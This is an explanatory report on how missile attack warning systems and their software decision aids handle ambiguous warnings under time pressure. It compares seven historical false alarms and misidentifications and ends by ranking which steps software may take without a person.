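# How automated decision aids should handle ambiguous attack warnings under time pressure

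## What an attack warning system does and how much time it has

An attack warning system is a network of sensors, communication links and people that detects an attack, usually by missiles or aircraft, and reports it to someone who can respond. Responses include sending people to shelters, firing an interceptor and, in a state with nuclear weapons, deciding whether to retaliate. An attack warning is a report, based on sensors or intelligence, that an attack may be under way. The signals behind it can be faint or ambiguous, and the people who receive it have minutes to judge it, or seconds if they are defending a ship. They use decision aids, which are software that detects, classifies, scores or recommends to support a human decision.

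The United States built its first warning radars in the 1950s to guard against Soviet bombers. In May 1963, an infrared sensor for the Air Force's MIDAS satellites detected a missile launch from space for the first time, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Warning systems for nuclear attack are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn leaders and carry their orders. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that American NC3 comprises more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Most also serve conventional forces.

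Minutes matter in the nuclear case because some states keep the option of launch on warning, retaliating after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. American planners wrote the option into the nuclear war plan during the Carter and Reagan administrations, according to the National Security Archive (2019). *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, traces the time pressure mainly to missiles in silos. Submarines on patrol can hide and bombers can relocate if the warning comes early enough, but a silo cannot move. Successive American administrations have kept the option while declining to rely on it. China is working towards a similar capability, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).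 Strategists dispute whether any state should have this option.

### From the launch to the president

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, issued Strategic Instruction 534-16 on missile warning in September 2011 and released a redacted copy in 2018. Hayes (2026) examines the 111-page document in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. He cautions that a newer text may have superseded it and that some of the equipment it covers may have been replaced, but he thinks the basic design still holds.

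Under the instruction, warning has three roles. Detection means picking out a "mission event", such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, from background noise and known satellites in orbit. Discrimination means analysing the event's location, direction and other characteristics to establish whether it threatens American interests. Notification means sending the results to command centres, with enough detail about who, what, when and where to make a decision. Each role produces anomalous reports at some rate. Strategic Command can trade that rate against performance, but according to the instruction, the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

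An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launched at the United States burns its engines for three to five minutes, according to SlashGear's *How Long Would It Take For A Missile From Russia To Reach The US?* The exhaust plume is bright in the infrared, so American satellites detect the heat, and relay stations pass the data to a control station in Colorado. When two satellites view the plume from different angles, operators can locate the missile in three dimensions and characterise it better. Strategic Command's instruction gives no American timings because the command blacked out the ten measures of performance. For comparison, the U.S. Department of Defense reports that China's satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, with an alert sent to a command centre within three to four minutes.

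Once the engines cut out, the plume disappears and the missile coasts through space for about 20 minutes. Radars then become the main source of information. The American radars are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland, England and elsewhere. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it climbs or flies into view, and the radar report comes later than the infrared one. The radar report adds a measured track, which computers use to predict where and when the warhead will land. Assessors treat a warning of attack on the United States as viable only after two types of sensor that use different physics both report it, a rule known as dual phenomenology.

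Next, human analysts check the data and weigh them against the international situation. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defence command, assesses whether North America is under attack. Officers and officials then confer by voice or video. Chambers and colleagues describe escalating levels of these conferences. Many never involve the president, and some end because the participants have found the warning false. The president joins only the most serious ones, to hear the assessment and consider the options.

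Warnings of shorter-range missiles aimed at forces or allies overseas use the same satellites but take a separate route. In 2011 the Army also had ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received satellite data directly and could warn local commanders without waiting for the United States. Commanders in these regions have chosen what the military calls "assured" warning. Under the instruction Hayes quotes, they prioritize the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and accept more false reports in exchange.

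### How the minutes go

The time for judgement is the missile's flight time minus the time needed to detect it, pass the report on and carry out a response. An ICBM takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The Nuclear Threat Initiative subtracts two minutes for launching American ICBMs, or 12 for launching missiles from submarines, which leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for warning and decision. If the first alert takes four minutes, as it reportedly can in China, 24 or 14 minutes remain for radar confirmation, assessment, the conferences and the briefing.

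Analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). David Wright, a physicist then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, also estimated "maybe 10 minutes" in The Independent's *Donald Trump would have '10 minutes to react'*. These estimates are not timings of real or rehearsed decisions, and they depend on what counts as a completed response. The Independent's article allows five minutes, rather than two, for American ICBMs to be in the air. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive, allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude. A difference of a few minutes in this assumption is a large share of the 10 minutes available.

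A submarine can fire from much closer. As early as 1968 a Strategic Air Command history favoured a "fire on warning" doctrine because Soviet submarine missiles might hit the American silos before the missiles inside could launch. Over a short range R, a missile on its lowest-energy arc flies for about √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The Earth's curvature makes longer flights take slightly more time than this, so a 2,000-kilometre flight takes about 12 minutes. The first alert takes four of those minutes and the launch takes two, which leaves six for radar confirmation, assessment, conferences and the president's decision. If the launch takes RAND's seven minutes instead, only one is left. An attacker can shorten the flight further by using a flatter trajectory, which requires more energy.

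For theatre missiles, the shorter-range ballistic missiles used in regional wars, the same formula gives a flight time of about four minutes over 300 kilometres and eight minutes over 1,000 kilometres, the latter corrected for curvature. An alert that took four minutes to arrive would reach people at the same time as a missile fired from 300 kilometres away, which explains the direct satellite links and the preference for speed over certainty. Harding (2026), in *‘Red Status. Possible incoming’*, reports an air defence officer's account of the frantic opening of Iran's attacks, under a headline about Kuwait's "longest five minutes".

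Ships have the least time. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the text of a CBS broadcast, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper says an anti-ship ballistic missile fired from Yemen travels at about 3,000 miles an hour, or 50 miles a minute. The captain of the destroyer USS Mason could see one coming one to two minutes out and had 9 to 15 seconds of that time to decide. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024), the Carney's captain gives a similar range of 9 to 20 seconds from start to finish. In those seconds, the crew had to determine whether the missile was inbound and whether the ship's weapons could reach it, and make sure nobody was out on deck.

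| Weapon | Flight time | Time left for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | just under 30 minutes | under 10 minutes for the president |
| Submarine-launched missile, 2,000 km | about 12 minutes (calculated) | one to six minutes for assessment and decision together |
| Theatre missile, 300 to 1,000 km | about four to eight minutes (calculated) | none to four minutes after a four-minute alert |
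| Anti-ship ballistic missile | up to about six minutes, with one to two in the ship's view | 9 to 20 seconds |

The rows differ in the consequences of acting on a false warning. If there is no attack, a captain who fires at the supposed missile wastes an interceptor, provided that nothing else is in the way, but a president who retaliates starts a nuclear war.

### Four ways a warning can turn out

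There are four possible outcomes, because an attack may or may not be under way and the system may or may not give a warning.

| | Attack under way | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning given** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning given** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Strategic Command has its own names for the two errors. A "false report" is a released report of a missile event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release. A "mission failure" is an event that met the criteria but for which no operator released a report. These are close to false alarm and miss, but the instruction's terms apply to reports of missile events, whereas the table's apply to warnings of attack. For example, a satellite crew that reports a foreign test rocket has reported correctly, but if someone further up the chain passes the report on as an attack, that warning is a false alarm.

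Almost none of the missiles the system detects have had anything to do with an attack on the United States, so nearly all of its work is correctly ruling one out. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles detected in an uneventful shift at the Colorado control station, and combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day.

Leaders can make two corresponding errors. Chambers and colleagues describe one as ordering a strike because of a false warning, bad information or too little deliberation, and the other as lacking the confidence to act in time when acting would have helped. They consider a massive American strike against no threat at all extremely unlikely. They worry more about misreadings during a real conflict, when some of the missiles are genuine and sensors may already be damaged.

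### Where the ambiguity comes from

It may be unclear whether anyone launched anything. Auroras, solar glare, radio interference and satellites can resemble a launch, and infrared sensors also pick up aircraft afterburners. Faulty equipment can display a missile that does not exist, and Chambers and colleagues add that a third party might hack the warning system to make a false one appear.

A real launch may threaten nobody. Strategic Command counts a missile event as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, interests or allies elsewhere. A missile's destination is not fixed while its engines are still burning, so the earliest report provides the least information about whether it is a threat. In September 2024 China fired an unarmed ICBM about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such launch over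 open ocean since 1980. It told the United States, Australia, France and some others beforehand, but not Japan or the Philippines, which therefore had no notice from China that the launch was a test.

A missile's payload is the hardest thing for a warning system to establish. Infrared satellites measure heat and radars measure position and movement, but neither shows whether a warhead is nuclear. For a long time range was a rough guide, since intercontinental missiles carried nuclear weapons. *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) points out that the Pentagon now lists one version of China's DF-27 as a conventionally armed missile with intercontinental range and another as an anti-ship missile. It adds that the Pentagon's 2024 report had raised the possibility of a nuclear payload too. Saltini and colleagues use the term "entanglement" for the wider problem that nuclear and conventional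 forces share launchers, command posts and communications, which makes it hard for an adversary to tell whether an action is nuclear or conventional.

Another minute of tracking can show that a missile exists and narrow down where it will land, but it usually won't reveal what the missile is carrying. For that, assessors must rely on intelligence and on their judgement of what the other side would want.

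### What software already does

Decision aids are used along the whole chain. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes American early warning as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches while human operators interpret the data and assess the threat. Saltini and colleagues give more detail, drawn from open sources because much of the system is classified. Software combines the raw sensor feeds and characterises possible threats. When the data cross a preset limit, for instance a large enough heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, the software generates an alert and classifies it. Other programs calculate trajectories and arrival times, keep track of which nuclear forces are ready, and set out options and their consequences for commanders. A person decides whether to launch, and software can then compose the authenticated order.

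The 2011 instruction also required an operator to release missile reports from the theatre warning software. In peacetime the operator had to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a report went out. The site commander could reduce this to one action in a crisis.

Some defensive systems fire without an operator judging each shot once a threat is very close. In early 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, according to Style Magazine's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. American destroyers in the area had until then stopped such missiles at eight miles or more. The Gravely shot this one down with its Close-In Weapon System, an automated gun for targets that have got past the ship's other defences.

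## What past false alarms show about causes and recovery

Seven false alarms left enough evidence to compare in some detail. Four were warnings of nuclear attack, two in the United States (1979 and 1980), one in the Soviet Union (1983) and one in Russia (1995). Nobody launched a weapon in response. In the other three, air defence crews mistook aircraft for attackers and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 and an American fighter jet in 2024.

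### Test data at NORAD, November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command post in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to other command posts, including the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. More than 200 of them appeared to come from submarines, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Jimmy Carter, which White House aide William Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

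NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulated data crossed into the live warning display. Nobody established how. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact fault. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. In the popular version, which the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this "wrong tape" story a distortion.

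Officers had very little time because missiles from nearby submarines could have landed within minutes. Brown wrote that staff at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than 60 seconds, and that a conference judged the warning spurious in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the data appeared to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The six- and eight-minute figures probably mark different moments in the same process.

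In those minutes the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown writes that commanders activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and did not raise the alert level of any nuclear forces.

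The error came to light because the command posts received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD's computers. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles coming from submarines. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start.

The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates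 them to 3 June 1980. Gates blames exercise tapes for the alarm, which points to November. The hour and the figure of 2,200 fit June better, because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and came from a fault that replaced zeros with twos.

NORAD spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software so that engineers would no longer run tests on the live system. Before the test site opened, the system again treated a test as real. On 5 March 1980, engineers were running simulations at a new west coast radar site that was not yet in service, and the system matched one simulated target to a real one. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), NORAD convened a conference about a minute after that simulation began.

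### A failed chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The screen cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles. All these warnings appeared to come from NORAD, but its own screens showed no missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) describes this sequence, which Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated at the request of the Armed Services Committee.

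The false alarm came from the way NORAD checked its communication lines. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent integrated circuit failed and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so a count of 000 could become 002 or 200. Different command posts received different numbers in different fields.

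A cheap chip failed, as any component can, and NORAD's design let the failure look like an attack. Popular accounts often mention only the chip. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts. *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper, records an earlier sign of the problem, a smaller version of the same event on 28 May.

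Bomber crews have only a few minutes to escape a submarine attack, so the duty controller at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert them on any indication of one. They ran to their aircraft and started the engines. When the screen cleared, the controller had them shut the engines down but stay on board. At the Pentagon, the duty officer convened a conference to evaluate the data, then escalated to a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standard procedure, that second conference led the airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

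All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater say they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. The last clue is less dependable than it looks because, according to *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985), testimony by the head of GAO, the four main command centres still had computers that processed data differently and could therefore reach different assessments from the same input.

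On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning appeared again. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. Afterwards NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled a warning, added software to check that outgoing messages matched the data behind them, and installed a display of what it was transmitting. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command now required its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers.

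### How near these alarms came to a launch

Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that American and Russian missile crews have each come close to launching twice since the late 1970s. The official records do not support this for the two American alarms. Hart and Goldwater rejected any suggestion that the June events had brought the country close to nuclear war. They argued that starting a bomber's engines helps it survive, and that an attack would require many further steps under senior civilian and military control. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the level that includes the president.

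Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in nine months, so a Warrior Maven writer is wrong to claim that no threat conference has ever taken place. The narrower claim, that no false alarm has led anyone to ask an American president to consider using nuclear weapons, is consistent with Hart and Goldwater's report.

Other officials used more alarming language. GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and Bowsher told Congress that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither statement mentions a step towards launching missiles, and "premature reactions" could mean only bombers taking off.

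The better reason for concern is what might have happened in worse circumstances. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in criticism summarised by the National Security Archive, points out that officers might have been jumpier if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if there had been a political crisis. They might then have launched bombers, or worse. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought that safeguards had weakened once planners wrote launch on warning into the war plan. Soviet officers might also have seen American forces going on alert and responded in kind. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

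These positions are compatible. In 1979 and 1980 the Americans were several decisions away from a launch, their sensors were working, and the world was calm enough for them to find the mistake. The controllers recognised the bad data quickly, but "an air of confusion" followed, and Senators Hart and Goldwater were uneasy about whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after the bad data.

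### How many false indications there were

Published totals of false alarms for these years range from four to more than 20,000 because they count different things. American officers handled possible warnings through an escalating series of conferences, and most of the totals count how often they reached a particular level.

| Number | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,703 | January 1979 to June 1980 | Routine missile display conferences, on events other than threatening or ambiguous launches |
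| 147 | January 1979 to June 1980 | Missile display conferences on detections that might threaten North America |
| 4 or 5 | January 1979 to June 1980 | Threat assessment conferences, which bring in more senior officers |
| 0 | Up to October 1980 | Missile attack conferences, which bring in the president |
| 2 or 3 a year | Before June 1980 | NORAD's estimate of false data caused by computer or communication faults |
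| 20,784 | 1977 to 1984 | "False indications" of missile attack, as counted by the Center for Defense Information |

All but the last figure come from Hart and Goldwater. Each of the routine conferences, about seven a day, took place either because a sensor had picked up a physical event, such as a heat source resembling a missile, or because operators had moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. Few of these were false alarms, because nobody had warned of an attack. The 147 conferences on possible threats, about two a week, were closer to false alarms, although some concerned real missiles on test flights. The estimate for computer faults is weak because NORAD kept no records of them before June 1980.

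There were few threat assessment conferences. Two were held over the alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980. Another was held on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the west coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the rules technically required the duty officer to bring in the defense secretary and others. Officers considered doing so, but no second radar was tracking the reported missile and they did not.

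The remaining conference, in March 1980, concerned four real missiles that the Soviet Union had launched from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of its troop training. The possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that the call ended after five minutes, once the points of impact were known. GAO counts a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980, but the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that officers kept the alarm from reaching that level.

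The largest count of false alarms is also the most widely repeated. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launch on warning, cites the Center for Defense Information for 20,784 false indications in eight years, of which more than 5 per cent were serious enough to need a second look. That is about 2,600 a year, including at least 130 serious ones. The Senate report lists 1,622 missile display conferences for 1979 and 2,228 for the first half of 1980, of which 3 to 5 per cent were about possible threats and the rest were routine. The figures are so similar in size and proportion that the Center was probably counting the same conferences. If so, most of its "false indications" were routine checks.

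A rising count does not show that the system was getting worse, either. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Marsh (1985) gives three reasons for the increase: more sensitive sensors had come into service, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. Marsh counts six false alarms at NORAD in 1978, 1979 and 1980. Researchers who treated every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm had used far larger numbers in their models of accidental war.

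### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet command centre south of Moscow received a satellite warning that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile. Warnings of four more missiles followed, and the computer gave the warnings its highest reliability rating. According to later explanations, the cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The satellites viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. Around the equinox, the sun, the clouds and one of the satellites briefly lined up.

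The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. Soviet ground radars could not yet check the warning, since any missiles would still have been below their horizon. Petrov reported a false alarm. He explained to *The Washington Post* in 1999 that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. The radars later detected nothing, which confirmed his judgement.

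Petrov had no launch button, although he is often remembered as the man who refused to press it. His job was to assess the warning and pass it on, and other officers would have had to agree before the Soviet leadership considered a launch. A false confirmation would still have been dangerous, because relations with Washington were very bad and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Nobody outside Russia can check most of the story, because it rests largely on what Petrov and his former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, said after the Soviet Union collapsed.

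### A research rocket off Norway, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian early warning radar on the Kola Peninsula detected a rocket climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea. Its speed and stage separation resembled those of a Trident missile from an American submarine. The rocket was a Black Brant XII, a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks beforehand, but the notice did not reach the radar crew.

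A missile fired from there could have reached Moscow in about 10 minutes. The warning went up the chain of command to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had for the first time used his "nuclear briefcase", the portable terminal for communicating with his commanders. Within several minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Svalbard.

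There is little public evidence for the common claim that Yeltsin was minutes from ordering a nuclear strike. Much of it comes from his own remarks, made when he had political reasons to look in command, and some Russian specialists doubt that the alarm was ever that serious. But the radar crew would clearly have had an innocent explanation before the rocket launched if one message had been passed on to their station.

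### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's data tapes that the aircraft had been climbing steadily on a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code.

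Fogarty found that Aegis, the ship's automated combat system, had recorded the aircraft correctly and that the crew had misinterpreted its displays, although the case is often cited as one in which a computer mistook an airliner for a fighter. One operator picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner. Other crew members then reported that the airliner was descending when it was not. The equipment made that mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small display and compare successive values to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens.

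The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. During that time the ship broadcast warnings. The airliner could not receive those on the military distress frequency, and its pilots may not have realised that the others were for them. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but the assessment did not change. The Vincennes fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on the airliner.

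Rogers had reason to fear the opposite mistake. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired in its own defence.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, January 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for retaliation. Shortly after 6 a.m., the operator of a mobile missile launcher near Tehran detected a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran's international airport for Kyiv. It appeared to the operator as a target approaching the capital from the south-west.

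In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's accident investigators found that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign its radar with north, which left every bearing wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like an incoming target. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. The rules required him to get permission before firing, but he launched a missile less than a minute after detecting the aircraft and a second one about 30 seconds later. All 176 people on board died.

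No one caught the error in time. For three days Iran blamed a technical fault in the aircraft, until videos, wreckage and foreign intelligence made that claim untenable. Ukraine and Canada rejected the official report as incomplete. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack on the aircraft. It held the operator responsible, along with Iran's civil and military authorities, who had kept the airspace open to civilian flights on a night when they expected an attack.

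### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. American aircraft had struck Houthi targets in Yemen hours before, and the Houthis had answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. When two F/A-18 Super Hornets came in to land, the Gettysburg's crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

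TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the findings of the Navy's investigation. Several systems that help tell friend from enemy were working badly at once. The equipment that reads aircraft identification signals failed intermittently, and the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had dropped out many times. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. The crew on duty did not know that the identification system was not working, so they could read the absence of a friendly signal as evidence of an enemy. The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew had not helped plan that day's strikes.

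The ship fired two missiles about a minute apart. The first destroyed a jet whose two crew members had ejected seconds earlier and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), the ship's crew also treated a third Super Hornet as a possible threat but did not fire at it.

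People outside the Gettysburg's command team noticed the mistake first. A legal officer elsewhere in the group saw "blue tracks", the symbol for friendly aircraft, on a contact that others were treating as a missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us". The Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Navy officials later said that the identification fault affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system.

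### Comparing the nuclear and air defence cases

| Case | Time to judge | Expectation of attack | Immediate response | Access to a second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Under six minutes to a verdict | Low | Fighters and a command post took off | Direct satellite and radar feeds |
| NORAD, 1980 | Minutes | Fairly low | Bomber crews started engines | Direct satellite and radar feeds |
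| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Minutes | High | Petrov reported a false alarm | Radars, but only later |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | About 10 minutes | Low | Warning reached the president | Further tracking by radar |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Three minutes 40 seconds | High, during a battle | Warned, then fired | The ship's own data, misread |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Under a minute | High, hours after Iran's own attack | Fired without permission | Command centre, out of contact |
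| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Two shots about a minute apart | High, after Houthi launches | Fired | Identification system and data link, both faulty |

Extra time helps less than one might expect unless someone can use it to look at evidence that might contradict the alarm. Rogers had almost four minutes, longer than officers in 1979 needed to see that something was wrong with their warning. Those officers could look at a working feed that did not pass through the faulty computer. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available throughout, but nobody showed it to Rogers in a form he would notice.

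The groups differ more clearly in what people expected. Every air defence crew had either just been in combat or was waiting for an attack. An unidentified aircraft is more likely to be hostile in those conditions, and it is reasonable to take that into account. But on the Vincennes, the expectation also affected how people read the instruments, so the reported descent looked like new evidence of an attack when it was partly a result of believing in one. Petrov is the exception among the nuclear cases, since he reached the right answer at a very tense time and without a second sensor. He relied on an argument about what a real attack would look like, which would have failed against an enemy who opened with a few missiles.

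The default action also differed. In the American nuclear system, officers took early steps that they could reverse, and a launch required a separate decision by the president, so nothing irreversible happened if people remained unsure. For a ship's captain, waiting could mean losing the ship, and firing to protect the crew killed the people in the aircraft. Iran's rules made holding fire the default, but they depended on an operator who believed he was under attack and could not reach anyone.

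The groups share some sources of error. Several times, a failure by equipment or people looked like information about the enemy: a test was mistaken for an attack, a broken chip produced a false missile count, a misaligned radar showed a false approaching target, and a failed identification system left an aircraft without a friendly signal. A decision aid that reported the condition of its inputs would have helped in most of these cases, though it would not have helped Petrov, whose satellite was working as designed.

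### What seven cases cannot establish

The two groups differ in all four respects at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed. The way the cases were selected makes the comparison even less reliable. The air defence cases are included because crews fired, but warships and missile batteries have correctly held fire on many occasions that were never publicly investigated. The nuclear cases are biased towards recoveries, because if an alarm had ended in nuclear war, few people might have been left to study it. Any surviving historian would therefore find a record of recoveries whether the danger had been small or large.

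Four recoveries would be weak evidence even without that problem. Suppose that each serious nuclear alarm has the same chance p of leading to a launch, independently of the others. The probability of four recoveries is then (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5 per cent for any p up to about 53 per cent. This upper limit on p depends almost entirely on which events one counts as serious. Counting the 147 American conferences on possible threats instead would lower it to about 2 per cent, but most of those conferences never put anyone under pressure to respond.

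Secrecy limits the record further. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm for decades, until the National Security Archive obtained a memorandum that mentioned it. Its details were still classified in 2012. Bowsher testified in 1985 that false events at NORAD had not stopped, but he did not describe any. Russia has released far less about its own alarms, and China has published no comparable history.

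## Deciding which steps the aid may take without a person

In 1979 NORAD's computers passed false attack data to other command posts without anyone's approval, and in 1980 standing instructions left a duty controller little choice but to alert the bombers. Neither action did much harm, because officers could reverse it.

The designer of a decision aid first has to decide which steps the software may take alone, because the right alarm threshold and the time to wait for more data both depend on what the alarm will trigger. False alarms are far more acceptable in an aid that only marks a screen than in one that fires a weapon.

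### Ranking the steps by the harm of a mistake

The table lists the seven steps between a sensor reading and a response, roughly in order of the harm they do if there is no attack. "Protect" covers measures that limit damage without striking anything, such as sounding sirens or starting bombers' engines.

| Step | Harm if there is no attack | Can people undo it? | Time available | What the aid may do alone |
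|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A false mark on a screen | Yes | Seconds | Everything |
| Classify | A wrong label that later steps rely on | Yes, while the original data stay visible | Seconds to a minute or so | Assign a provisional label |
| Notify | Lost attention, and fear if the public hears | Mostly, with a prompt correction | Seconds to a few minutes | Alert duty crews, and the public only where flight times are very short |
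| Recommend | A person may act on bad advice | Yes, until someone acts | Seconds on a ship, minutes for a president | Set out options |
| Protect | Disruption, accidents, and preparations that an adversary may notice | Mostly | Seconds to minutes | Take cheap measures that an adversary cannot see |
| Intercept | Anything from a wasted interceptor to a destroyed airliner | No | 9 to 15 seconds on a ship, under five minutes against an ICBM whose engines are burning | Fire in the last seconds, under conditions people have set beforehand |
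| Retaliate | Nuclear war | No | Under 10 minutes on warning, much longer for forces that survive an attack | Nothing |

Software already does most of the detecting, and no crew could watch the raw sensor feeds. Classification can be automatic too, but people may rely on a wrong label when they make later decisions. On the Vincennes, one operator attached a military code to an airliner, and others then based their judgements on it. An automatic label should therefore stay open to correction, with the data behind it in view.

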